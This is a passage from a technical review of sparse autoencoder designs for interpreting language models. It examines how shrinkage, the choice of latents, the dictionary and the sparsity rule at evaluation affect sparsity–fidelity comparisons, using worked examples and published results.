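Some evidence suggests that this happens in real SAEs. Gao and colleagues automatically described GPT-2 Small latents as short token patterns with wildcards, then checked how well each pattern predicted where its latent was active. At the same width and similar L0, the patterns' recall (the share of activations they caught) was over 1.5 times as high for TopK as for L1, and their precision was at least 0.9 times as high. They take this as a sign that TopK has fewer spurious activations, because it effectively sets small ones to zero. The result fits the explanation, but it could also arise if L1 latents had more complicated meanings.

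One check is to set activations below a small cutoff to zero, then measure L0 and the error again. If L0 falls sharply and the error hardly changes, the original count was inflated. But the cutoff turns the L1 SAE into a JumpReLU SAE after training, so every design in the comparison should get the same treatment.

Another option is to weight the count by importance. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate each active latent's effect on the language model's score for the correct next token, scale the sizes of these effects to sum to one, and compute $e^{S}$, where $S$ is their entropy. This gives an effective number of active latents, which is 10 if 50 latents are active but ten of them share the whole effect equally. Across the JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs they tested, effects were more spread out at higher L0, most strongly for TopK. They warn against drawing conclusions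 about the quality of the latents from this result. The comparison also left out L1 SAEs, for which the measure would be most informative.

### Noise between runs, and single numbers

Two runs with identical settings differ in both L0 and fidelity. The gated tables contain a few such repeats, but don't show what differed between them. At layer 20 of the residual stream, three runs with $\lambda = 0.0005$ have L0s of 28.0, 28.5 and 29.3 and recover 98.53%, 98.58% and 98.62%. Most of this variation is along the curve, since the denser SAEs are also more faithful by about the amount expected from its slope. Interpolation removes this kind of noise, which remains when SAEs are compared by nearest-run matching.

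Other repeats are much less reassuring. At layer 13, two gated runs with $\lambda = 0.0001$ and the same learning rate ended at 96.8 and 146.1 active latents. For attention outputs at the same layer, loss recovered drops from 76.6% to 63.8% as L0 rises from 13.2 to 28.1. The underlying change in the language model's loss is only 0.0018, but zeroing this site raises the loss by just 0.014, so the rescaling turns a tiny wobble into 13 points. (The gated tables for Gemma-7B also contain four negative L0s, which are impossible for a mean count. Anyone fitting a curve to them should leave those rows out.)

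Repeating every run with several seeds would show how much of a gap between designs is noise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use five seeds at each L0, and for most designs the spread is too small to see on their plots. This is practical because one SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on their synthetic data. They consider repeated runs often prohibitively expensive for SAEs on language models, and they report that downstream benchmark scores on Gemma 2 2B are too noisy to show small differences between designs. The small spread on synthetic data doesn't show that a single run on a language model is equally repeatable.

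The ratio of two designs' delta LM losses at equal L0 summarizes their difference well if it stays roughly constant across the range, as it would if the curves were nearly parallel on log-log axes. On the Gemma-7B residual stream at layer 20, the L1 loss is about 2.5 times the gated loss near L0 = 10, 1.9 times near 28 and 2.2 times near 46, so "about twice" is a fair summary. A single ratio would be misleading for BatchTopK and JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B, because their loss curves cross and the ratio depends on which part of the range one averages over.

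Fitting a formula to the whole curve keeps more of the information. For TopK SAEs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted normalised MSE as a function of width $n$ and $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

The second term is error that remains at any width. At $n = 32{,}768$ the formula gives 0.47 for $k = 32$ and 0.39 for $k = 128$, of which 0.20 and 0.18 are irreducible. The six fitted numbers describe one design on one model, and only while $k$ is small, since reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the dimension of the activations. Two designs could differ in any of the six, and a sweep with five or six points at one width has far too few points to estimate them all. For most published comparisons, the plotted points, with their exact L0s in a table, therefore remain the most useful summary.

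## Separating shrinkage from the choice of latents

Shrinkage is the easiest to fix of the possible causes of a gap at equal L0, because a correction after training can leave the encoder's choice of latents and the dictionary unchanged. Several groups have applied such corrections to L1 SAEs and measured how much of the gap to the newer designs disappears. If the whole gap disappeared, gated and TopK SAEs would offer little beyond what correcting an existing L1 SAE could achieve.

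### One latent at a time

Take a latent whose decoder direction $v$ has length one, and suppose the activation vector contains $a$ times $v$ plus other things perpendicular to it. If the latent outputs $f$, it contributes $(a-f)^2$ to the squared error, and the L1 penalty adds $\lambda f$. Setting the derivative of $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ to zero gives

$$f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2} \quad \text{if } a > \frac{\lambda}{2}, \qquad f = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}.$$

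The L1 penalty reduces every active latent by the same amount, $\lambda/2$, however strong it is. A hard threshold does not penalize activation size, so a latent that passes it keeps $f = a$.

Suppose a vector has three perpendicular contributions of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, with $\lambda = 0.4$. The L1 rule subtracts 0.2 from each and sets any negative result to zero, so only the first two latents stay active. A hard threshold at 0.2 keeps the same two.

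| Rule | 1.0 becomes | 0.5 becomes | 0.1 becomes | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| L1, everything multiplied by 1.30 | 1.04 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.024 |
| L1, 0.2 added to each active latent | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Hard threshold at 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 |

L0 is two in every row. On a frontier plot, the L1 SAE would have nine times the error of the hard threshold at equal sparsity, even though both have the same dictionary and the same active latents. In this idealised setting, shrinkage adds $\lambda^2/4$ to the error for each active latent, which is 0.04 here.

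The best single rescaling factor, 1.30, removes most of the excess error but not all of it. Shrinkage subtracts a constant, so multiplying both latents by the same factor leaves the strong one slightly too high and the weak one too low. Giving each latent its own factor would fix this token, but no single factor is right for a latent that contributes 1.0 on one token and 0.5 on another. Adding back the constant works for both tokens and turns the latent into a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.2.

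### Measuring the bias

For a trained SAE nobody knows the correct values $a$, so researchers need a measure that uses only the inputs and the reconstructions. In the gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues define the relative reconstruction bias $\gamma$ through the best single rescaling:

$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'} \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}/\gamma' - x\|_2^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}\cdot x]}.$$

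If dividing all reconstructions by 0.8 would minimise the error, $\gamma$ is 0.8. An SAE without a systematic bias has $\gamma = 1$, and shrinkage pushes it below 1. In the example above, the L1 rule has $\gamma = 0.73/0.95 = 0.77$, and $1/0.77$ is the factor of 1.30. (An early version of the gated paper contained an error in the derivation of $\gamma$; the formula here is the corrected one.)

A simpler idea is to compare the lengths of $\hat{x}$ and $x$. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, did this for L1 SAEs on the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model. In five of the layers the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the input's length. But some of that loss has nothing to do with the penalty. Setting $\gamma = 1$ and rearranging gives

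$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|_2^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2,$$

so an unbiased SAE still produces reconstructions that are too short, by whatever it fails to reconstruct. If it misses 13% of the squared length, its length ratio is about 0.93 with no shrinkage at all.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues plot $\gamma$ for SAEs on GELU-1L, a one-layer language model. It stays close to 1 for gated SAEs, but for L1 SAEs it is below 1 and falls further as $\lambda$ rises, as the derivation predicts. Their results on Pythia-2.8B are similar.

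Because $\gamma$ is an average, a value of 1 doesn't guarantee correct magnitudes. After the global rescaling in the table, $\gamma$ is exactly 1, yet both active values are wrong and the error is more than twice what it could be.

### Corrections that stay the same for every token

Wright and Sharkey also tried to repair their SAEs, which had 2,048 latents on 512-dimensional activations and between 13 and 80 active latents per token. They inserted a learned factor for each latent between the encoder and the decoder, then continued training without the sparsity penalty. They held the encoder fixed, which meant L0 couldn't change. For each variant, they report the reduction in mean squared error and how much of the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) the repair removed, both averaged over the layers.

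| What they fine-tuned | Squared error removed | Perplexity rise removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (ordinary training continued) | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| One factor per latent | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Factors and decoder bias | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Factors, decoder bias and decoder directions | 8.8% | 24.1% |

Training parts of the encoder as well made many more latents active, because the loss no longer kept them at zero.

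Even when the repair included the decoder, more than 90% of the squared error remained. The repair had a larger effect on the language model's predictions, so shrinkage seems to harm them more than its share of the squared error would suggest. In layer 6, the original reconstructions already had 99.5% of the input's length, which looks like no shrinkage, but the full repair cut the error there by 12%, the most of any layer. Some latents may have been too weak and others too strong, or the benefit may have come from the small rotation of the decoder directions. Either way, an average length close to the input's is weak evidence that the magnitudes are right.

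Their data also contradict part of the single-latent derivation, in which shrinkage does not depend on how often a latent is active. As predicted, the learned factors were larger for latents with weaker activations (a correlation of −0.71 with log strength), but they were also larger for latents that were active more often (0.79 with log frequency). Both relationships remained after controlling for the other variable. Real latents overlap and their encoders are noisy, so the formula $a - \lambda/2$ is only a first approximation.

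Wright and Sharkey's post appeared two months before the gated paper, so it doesn't include a comparison with a newer design. Rajamanoharan and colleagues make that comparison using a correction they call "baseline + rescale & shift". They train an L1 SAE on GELU-1L's MLP activations, at the same width as the gated SAE, and freeze it. Then they learn a scaling factor and an additive constant for each latent and apply them to the frozen pre-activations when computing magnitudes. The original pre-activations still determine which latents are active. Formally, this is a gated SAE whose directions all come from L1 training, and any improvement over the L1 SAE must come from better magnitudes.

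The correction removed the shrinkage and raised loss recovered slightly at each L0, but most of the gap to the gated SAEs remained. "Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" concludes from this that gated training learns better encoder and decoder directions as well as overcoming shrinkage.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond the experiment, which freezes both the directions and the point at which each latent becomes active. Any stray weak activations in the L1 SAE stay in the corrected version and still count towards L0. They may also limit the correction. Adding 0.2 to a latent repairs a real activation that was 0.2 too low, but it turns a stray activation of 0.01 into an error of 0.21. If a latent has many stray activations, training will settle on a smaller constant than its real activations need. Part of the remaining gap could therefore come from badly placed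 cut-offs on good directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest in their closing remarks that pruning weak activations after training might close some of the gap.

### Refitting each token separately

A fixed correction per latent is exact only when the active latents are perpendicular. Suppose two latents are active together and their decoder directions have cosine similarity $c$. Minimising the penalised error over both values shows that each one loses

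$$\frac{\lambda/2}{1 + c}$$

compared with the best unpenalised values. For $\lambda = 0.4$ that is 0.2 when $c = 0$, about 0.13 when $c = 0.5$, and 0.4 when $c = -0.5$. The same latent needs a different correction depending on its company, so no constant suits every token.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by solving for the latents' values again on each token. They run the encoder and record only which latents are active. With the decoder fixed, they then search for the non-negative values of those latents that minimise the squared error. They use projected gradient descent, which takes ordinary gradient steps and resets any negative value to zero. No correction of magnitudes can achieve a lower squared error with the same active latents and decoder.

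For L1 SAEs, the refitted values tended to be larger than the originals, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and went equally in both directions. Refitting improved the reconstruction and the language model's loss for both designs but closed only part of the gap between them.

Refitting also improves TopK, because it corrects every error in the encoder's magnitudes, including plain noise, and not just shrinkage. The fair comparison is therefore between the refitted L1 curve and the refitted TopK curve.

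Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the refit in July 2026 in a setting where the true features are known. A toy model compresses 32 features, each absent 95% of the time, into 8 dimensions. It gives up on 10 of them and represents the other 22 well. Bal trained L1 and TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the 8-dimensional activations, using three random seeds per setting, and counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. The most useful comparison is at about four active latents:

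| | L1 | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4.42 | 4.00 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.0143 | 0.0106 |
| Share of the 22 features recovered | 77% | 100% |
| Error removed by refitting | 91.2% | 64.8% |
| Average change in active values | +22.5% | −0.05% |
| Error after refitting, estimated | 0.0013 | 0.0037 |

The last row, which Bal doesn't report, is the original error multiplied by the share that remains after refitting. It is a rough estimate because the errors are averages over seeds and the refit used a separate batch of data. The L1 SAE had more error than the TopK SAE before refitting, but has about a third as much afterward, with slightly more active latents. Bad magnitudes were more than enough to explain TopK's lead in reconstruction here. Refitting doesn't change the dictionary, so TopK keeps its lead in recovered features.

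This is a very easy setting for refitting, though. Four adjustable values can fit a lot of an 8-dimensional vector, while a language model's activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The TopK column gives a sense of the problem. Refitting removed almost two thirds of its error without changing the average activation, so that improvement can't be a correction of shrinkage, and some of the L1 SAE's 91.2% is presumably of the same kind. The 22.5% rise in its active values is the cleaner sign of shrinkage. (At L0s of 9 to 13, Bal finds TopK's error about ten times lower than L1's. But eight independent directions already span the whole space, so reconstruction there is hardly a test of sparse coding.)

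Bal's audit also shows that a latent can match a feature's direction without responding to the feature, so directions alone are not enough to judge a dictionary. In the TopK SAE that recovered all 22 features, two of the matching latents never became active when their feature was the only one present. The toy model had stored each of these features exactly opposite another one, and the SAE had learned a single direction for the pair. Latent activations can't be negative, so the latent responded to only one of the two features, but the recovery score ignores sign and counted both. In the toy model, Bal ran this check on TopK SAEs only. In a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, one of the seven features that Bal counted as recovered also had a matching latent that never became active for it. Seven features are too few to show whether one design has the problem more often than another.

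Refitting also changes the effects of interventions somewhat. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) refitted active values in published SAEs for Gemma and Llama models. In one test, they took pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects and used a fixed group of 12 latents to push Llama 3.1 8B from "is" to "are" or the reverse. This succeeded on 175 of 304 inputs with the encoder's own values. With refitted values scaled to the same overall size, 11 of those inputs failed and one new input succeeded. When they instead scaled the refitted intervention to change the model's output distribution by the same amount, every outcome was the same as with the encoder's values. They don't treat the encoder's values as correct, so the differences don't count against refitting, but a refitted SAE isn't quite interchangeable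 with the original.

### Replacing the encoder

Refitting keeps the encoder's choice of latents, so comparing dictionaries alone requires discarding that choice too. In an appendix to the gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace the encoders of trained L1 and gated SAEs with gradient pursuit, a greedy algorithm. At each step, it adds to the active set the decoder direction that best matches the remaining error, then adjusts all the active values to reduce the error. It stops when it reaches the desired number of latents. The researchers keep the values non-negative, as in an SAE. Because the number of latents is a setting of the algorithm, each dictionary gives a whole sparsity–fidelity curve.

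Finding the best code is computationally intractable, but gradient pursuit does much better than an SAE encoder, and its result is treated as a practical upper bound on what an encoder could achieve.

With $E$ for the error of an SAE using its own encoder, and $E^*$ for the error of the same dictionary with new codes at the same L0, the gap between the designs splits exactly:

$$E_{\text{L1}} - E_{\text{gated}} = \underbrace{(E_{\text{L1}} - E^*_{\text{L1}}) - (E_{\text{gated}} - E^*_{\text{gated}})}_{\text{encoders}} + \underbrace{E^*_{\text{L1}} - E^*_{\text{gated}}}_{\text{dictionaries}}.$$

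The dictionary term was small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that gated dictionaries had a small but real advantage at most target sparsities, and they describe the difference between the best dictionary of each kind as marginal. The encoder term was larger, with gated encoders coming much closer to gradient pursuit than L1 encoders did. Even with the rescale-and-shift correction, an L1 SAE fell further short of gradient pursuit than the gated SAE did. Since magnitudes explain only a little of the gap and dictionaries not much more, the choice of latents probably accounts for most of it.

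This is hard to reconcile with their reading of the rescaling test, which partly credited better decoder directions. The dictionaries' different training sparsities probably explain the conflict. The best L1 dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, and the best gated one from an SAE with an L0 of about 20 (20 in the text, "around 30" in a figure caption). Dictionaries from denser SAEs did better even when gradient pursuit could use only ten latents. For example, one trained at an L0 of about 100 beat one trained at about 10.

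The rescaling test does not use that good dictionary at low L0. It corrects each L1 SAE but keeps that SAE's own dictionary, so near an L0 of 20 it uses worse directions, learned under a strong penalty. Both results can therefore be right. L1 training can find directions nearly as good as those from gated training, but only with a weak penalty, and the encoder learned with them activates several times as many latents.

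Shrinkage is one plausible reason a strong penalty would damage the dictionary. In the worked example, the L1 reconstruction leaves 0.2 of each active direction unexplained, and the decoder receives gradients from that error during training. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) raises a related concern, that shrunken values make the decoder underestimate what the active latents contribute. Its method has no learned encoder. Instead, it solves for sparse values on every input and refits them without the penalty before each dictionary update. If shrinkage harms the dictionary during training, rescaling the values afterwards cannot undo that harm, so the small gains from rescaling understate the full harm from shrinkage.

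The gradient-pursuit result has limitations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that weak activations may inflate the figure of 99, in which case the two best dictionaries come from SAEs of more similar sparsity than it seems. They don't quantify "marginal" or report repeated runs. Bricken and colleagues had earlier objected that a strong search algorithm may find features in the activations that the language model itself couldn't read out. A dictionary that does well with gradient pursuit also isn't necessarily as useful with a one-step encoder.

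Choi and colleagues report exact numbers for a similar test on synthetic data. Each input has 768 dimensions and combines about 60 of several thousand random directions, each equally likely to appear. After training L1 and TopK SAEs, they freeze the decoders and recompute the latent values with FISTA, an iterative solver for L1-penalised reconstruction. In the table, dictionary similarity is the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions, and $R^2$ is the share of variance explained.

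| True directions | Design | L0 with encoder | L0 after recoding | Dictionary similarity | $R^2$ with encoder | $R^2$ after recoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 3,000 | L1 | 67.4 | 63.8 | 0.983 | 0.659 | 0.885 |
| about 3,000 | TopK | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0.982 | 0.812 | 0.920 |
| about 6,000 | L1 | 76.5 | 75.6 | 0.970 | 0.633 | 0.872 |
| about 6,000 | TopK | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0.810 | 0.646 | 0.699 |

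With 3,000 directions, TopK's lead in $R^2$ falls from 15.3 points to 3.5, so by the identity above, about three quarters of the lead comes from the encoder. The two dictionaries are equally close to the true directions.

With 6,000 directions, the L1 and TopK SAEs reconstruct almost equally well using their own encoders, but the L1 dictionary is much closer to the true one (similarity 0.970 against 0.810). This advantage shows up in the reconstruction only after recoding. The L1 SAE has about 16 more active latents, which helps its $R^2$, but extra active latents after training can't explain the difference in dictionary similarity. With 12,000 directions, both dictionaries are poor, and TopK reconstructs better (0.400 against 0.268) even though its dictionary is worse (0.181 against 0.367).

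The features here are random directions with equal frequencies, which is unlikely to be true of features in language models. The figures could be quite different with a harder distribution or another method of keeping TopK latents alive. They still show that a higher frontier doesn't always mean a better dictionary. Like the gradient-pursuit test, they also show that an L1 autoencoder can score poorly because of its encoder even when its dictionary is good.

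### Changing only the penalty

All of these tests start from SAEs that have already been trained. Another approach is to keep the JumpReLU activation function and train it with an L1 penalty instead of the L0 one. When a reader asked about this in the discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, the post that announced the design, Rajamanoharan replied that the swap made the curves worse. He couldn't remember whether they were above or below those of gated SAEs, but said they were "definitely not significantly better".

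That would be expected if the penalty matters and the threshold alone isn't enough. An L1 penalty still grows with the size of a JumpReLU latent's activation, so training again favors shrinking it, even though the activation function no longer requires it. Rajamanoharan guesses that gated SAEs roughly approximate JumpReLU SAEs with an L1 loss, which fits the equivalence of their encoders. The opposite combination, an L0 penalty with a plain ReLU, wasn't possible in their setup because the penalty trains only the thresholds and a plain ReLU has none.

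He was speaking from memory and gave no figures, and the swap can change the activation values, the set of active latents and the dictionary at the same time. Refitting the activation values in both versions, while keeping each version's set of active latents fixed, would show how much of the loss comes from shrinkage.

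## When the sparsity rule differs between training and evaluation

Refitting keeps each token's active latents and changes only their values. The rule that selects the latents can also change after training. BatchTopK SAEs switch rules by design, a TopK SAE can be run at a different $k$, and a cutoff can remove an L1 SAE's weakest activations. Each of these changes moves an SAE on the frontier plot without changing its weights.

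### Exactly k latents, or k on average

TopK uses $k$ latents on every token. For L1, gated and JumpReLU SAEs, L0 is an average over tokens, so they can use few latents on a simple token and many on a complicated one.

Suppose two tokens have contributions that are all perpendicular, so leaving one out adds its squared size to the error. Token A has two contributions, with squared sizes 9 and 4. Token B has six, each with a squared size of 1. With $k = 4$ per token, two of token A's places go to latents with negligible activations, while two of token B's contributions are left out, so the total error is 2. If the tokens share a budget of 8 instead, two places go to A and six to B, and the error is 0. The mean L0 is 4 in both cases.

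With a fixed dictionary of perpendicular directions, the best division of the budget is never worse than TopK, because four places each is one way to divide eight. This guarantee doesn't extend to trained SAEs, because their directions overlap and the selection rule affects what they learn. Still, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues list the fixed count as a limitation of TopK. They call it likely suboptimal and say they would ideally constrain the mean.

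At L0 = 32, a TopK SAE meets a stricter condition than a JumpReLU SAE because it is limited to 32 active latents on every token, while the JumpReLU SAE only has to average 32. The TopK dictionary may therefore be just as good even if its curve lies slightly lower. However, the average doesn't show how many latents are active on the busiest tokens, which matters to anyone who wants to read through all the latents active on one of them.

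### How BatchTopK works

Bussmann and colleagues designed BatchTopK to drop TopK's fixed count per token but keep direct control of L0. At each training step, the encoder computes pre-activations for a batch of $n$ tokens. The method keeps the $n \times k$ largest across the whole batch and sets the rest to zero. In their GPT-2 Small experiments, each batch has 4,096 tokens and the autoencoder has 12,288 latents, so at $k = 32$ BatchTopK keeps 131,072 of about 50 million pre-activations. The decoder reconstructs each token from its remaining latents, and the loss is the same as for TopK, including the auxiliary term for dead latents.

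Only the total $n \times k$ has to be a whole number, so $k$ can be a fraction. *Sparse but Wrong* uses a fractional $k$ to train a toy SAE at an L0 of 1.8.

Bussmann and colleagues plotted how many latents a BatchTopK SAE used per token. Some tokens used one latent and others used more than 80. A peak at the low end came from the marker that opens each text, whose activations contain little information. A TopK SAE would still have used $k$ latents on it.

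With batch selection, the latents active on a token depend on the other tokens in the batch. In the example above, token B keeps all six contributions when it shares a budget of 8 with token A. If it shares the budget with another token like itself, the two have twelve contributions for eight places. An SAE that gives different codes for the same token would be awkward to use, so Bussmann and colleagues replace the ranking with a threshold after training. They record the smallest activation that survived in each of a number of batches and take the average:

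$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{f_i(x) : x \in X,\ f_i(x) > 0\}\big],$$

where $X$ is a batch. At evaluation, a latent is active on a token when its pre-activation exceeds $\theta$, whatever the other tokens are. Training doesn't learn $\theta$ by gradient descent, as it does the thresholds of a JumpReLU SAE.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this procedure. It trains with exact batch selection and estimates $\theta$ from statistics of the top activations during training. It calls the thresholded form equivalent to batch selection, which is true only for a batch whose own cutoff equals $\theta$.

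### Why L0 can drift away from k

In training, each batch has its own cutoff, which makes the mean count exactly $k$. At evaluation the cutoff is fixed, and the count depends on the text:

$$\text{L0}_{\text{eval}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{lat}}} P_{\text{eval}}\big(\pi_i(x) > \theta\big),$$

where $n_{\text{lat}}$ is the width and $P_{\text{eval}}$ is the probability over evaluation tokens. Nothing in this formula contains $k$.

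On held-out text from the training source, the drift should be small if the batches are large, because the cutoff then hardly varies between them. Small batches differ more in content, and the count isn't a linear function of the threshold, so the average cutoff may not give an average count of $k$. A threshold can also be out of date if it was estimated while the weights were still changing.

Text of a different kind is the bigger concern. In the earlier example, token A has two contributions, of sizes 3 and 2, and token B has six of size 1. Any threshold between the negligible activations and 1 gives the ideal selection. The table compares a threshold of 0.5 with TopK at $k = 4$ on four kinds of text.

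| Evaluation text | L0, TopK | Error per token, TopK | L0, threshold | Error per token, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equally often | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Only tokens like A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Only tokens like B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| A and B equally often, all sizes at 40% | 4 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.48 |

The L0 differs from 4 in three of the four rows. In the third row, the threshold does better than TopK partly because it uses 50% more latents. In the last row, all of B's contributions fall below the threshold, and TopK does better because it depends only on their order.

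L1, gated and JumpReLU SAEs also have fixed cutoffs, so their L0 changes with the text. If a researcher matches the L0 of several designs on the training distribution, their L0s may differ on code or another language. A TopK SAE keeps the same L0 on any text, so unfamiliar text affects only its error.

Bussmann and colleagues report their BatchTopK results by $k$ and give no separate count under the threshold, so they don't show how large the drift is in practice. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) trains a BatchTopK SAE with $k = 64$ on a model's representations of molecules and uses an automated test to confirm that the mean count in a batch equals $k$. This test catches programming errors, but it can't detect drift under a threshold, because batch selection would pass it on any data.

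The scaling formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for TopK SAEs on GPT-4 gives a rough estimate of how a drift in L0 affects reconstruction error. At a width of 32,768 and $k = 32$, it predicts that a 10% increase in L0 lowers normalised MSE by about 1.3%. A drift of that size would not explain a large gap between designs, but it could change the order of two that are nearly tied.

### Running a TopK SAE at another k

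After training, Gao and colleagues replaced $k$ with a range of other values $k'$ and measured the error for each. This experiment appears in the preprint of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* but not in the main text of the conference version. Reconstruction improves as $k'$ rises to the trained $k$. It keeps improving slightly beyond that point, as Makhzani and Frey had found in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). At still higher values the error gets substantially worse, although the language model's loss worsens less. Gao and colleagues describe this as a sort of overfitting to $k$.

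This is probably because training never decodes the latents ranked below $k$ on a token, so their pre-activations on that token aren't trained to be accurate magnitudes. The values ranked just below $k$ may be real contributions that narrowly missed the cutoff. Those further down are more likely to be noise or to duplicate what the active latents have already reconstructed.

Lowering $k$ causes a different problem. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at $k$ = 32, 64 and 128, and ran each one at many other values. The SAEs performed poorly below the $k$ they were trained at. To see why, they counted the latents in the $k$ = 128 SAEs that were active on fewer than one token in 100,000. This count rose as they lowered $k$.

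This makes sense because a latent that usually ranks between 33rd and 128th on its tokens is almost never active at $k = 32$. The SAE still has 65,536 latents but uses fewer of them than an SAE trained at $k = 32$. Comparing the two at equal width and L0 would then disadvantage the SAE trained at the larger $k$.

BatchTopK behaves better when $k$ goes up. The SAE trained at 128 kept improving as the number of active latents rose from 128 to 512. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this to training, where the number of active latents varied by token and some tokens already used many more than the average.

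### Replacing k with a threshold

Gao and colleagues also replaced the TopK rule with a fixed threshold at evaluation and varied the threshold to trace a curve. Below the trained L0, this curve coincides with the one from varying $k'$. Above it, the threshold does worse than varying $k'$ at the same mean L0. A threshold lets some tokens use more latents than others, and at a high mean L0 many tokens use far more than the count used in training. A TopK SAE is trained with a fixed count, so it doesn't get the benefit of a flexible count shown in the two-token example.

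Balagansky and colleagues took SAEs trained at an L0 of 64 and measured the effect of switching from keeping the 64 largest latents on each token to using a threshold. They chose each SAE's threshold so that the expected number of active latents was also 64. Switching to the threshold lowered the TopK SAE's explained variance from 0.8577 to 0.8511 and raised the BatchTopK SAE's by 0.0013.

They don't consider the difference of 0.0066 significant, and it does look small. But the unexplained part rises by 4.6%, from 0.1423 to 0.1489, which could matter when two designs are close. The two changes also go in opposite directions, so switching both SAEs from a fixed count to a threshold shifts the comparison with TopK by 0.0079 in BatchTopK's favour. Evaluating every SAE with the same rule favours the design whose training was closer to that rule. Comparing each SAE under its own intended rule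 avoids this, as long as the measured L0s match. These results come from single SAEs at one site, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight.

### Training one SAE for many values of k

One way to stop an SAE from overfitting to $k$ is to train it at several values together. Gao and colleagues' Multi-TopK loss adds a second reconstruction, from a larger set of latents:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} = \mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\mathcal{L}(4k).$$

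Here $\mathcal{L}(k)$ is the squared error when the decoder uses the $k$ largest activations. For $k = 32$, the second term also trains the latents ranked 33rd to 128th on each token. Adding this term was enough to make reconstruction improve steadily over all tested values of $k'$, and it almost removed the difference between a fixed count and a fixed threshold. However, the error at $k$ itself was slightly higher than with ordinary TopK training.

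Balagansky and colleagues take this further with HierarchicalTopK, which averages the error over every count up to a maximum $K$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hier}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \|x - \hat{x}_j\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ largest activations. The strongest latent contributes to all $K$ terms and the weakest only to the last, so training puts the most pressure on the latents that would survive a low $k$.

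The sum takes little compute, because adding the latents' contributions one at a time, from largest to smallest, produces every $\hat{x}_j$ in a single pass. Balagansky and colleagues report a faster training step than with the original TopK code, but the speedup comes from their rewritten software. With the same software improvements, an ordinary TopK step takes 9.92 milliseconds and a hierarchical one 10.05. Including only every eighth value of $j$ in the loss gave the same results as including all of them. Including only every 64th made the SAE clearly worse for $j$ below 128 but better above it.

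A single HierarchicalTopK SAE with $K = 128$ matched or beat the separately trained TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs at every sparsity level up to 128. It also kept more latents in use as $k$ fell. Replacing its top-k selection with a threshold made almost no difference.

Surprisingly, Balagansky and colleagues' method lost nothing at the baselines' own values of $k$, whereas Multi-TopK lost a little. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the two training losses sum over different values of $k$ and weight them differently, and the experiments use different language models. Balagansky and colleagues tested only one site in one model. They also list the same learning rate for all their SAEs, so some of the lead could come from baselines that would have done better with a different rate.

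These methods also complicate the frontier plot, because a whole HierarchicalTopK curve comes from one set of weights. Comparing it with a curve that uses a separately trained SAE for each point is fair to HierarchicalTopK, since making one set of weights work at every $k$ is harder. Tracing a TopK curve by changing $k$ on one SAE would be unfair, because the points away from the trained $k$ understate how well TopK can perform.

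### Pruning an L1 SAE after training

Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggested pruning an L1 SAE's weak activations to narrow the gap to gated SAEs. Pruning removes the stray activations that inflate L0, but it also changes how one can reach a low L0. Ordinarily one raises $\lambda$, which shrinks every activation further. With pruning, one can train with a weak penalty and remove the smallest activations afterwards. Suppose a token has perpendicular contributions of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3, and only two latents may be active. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.6$ subtracts 0.3 from each, which leaves 0.7, 0.2 and 0, with a squared error of 0.27. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ leaves 0.95, 0.45 and 0.25, and pruning the last one gives a squared error of 0.095, about a third as much with the same number of active latents.

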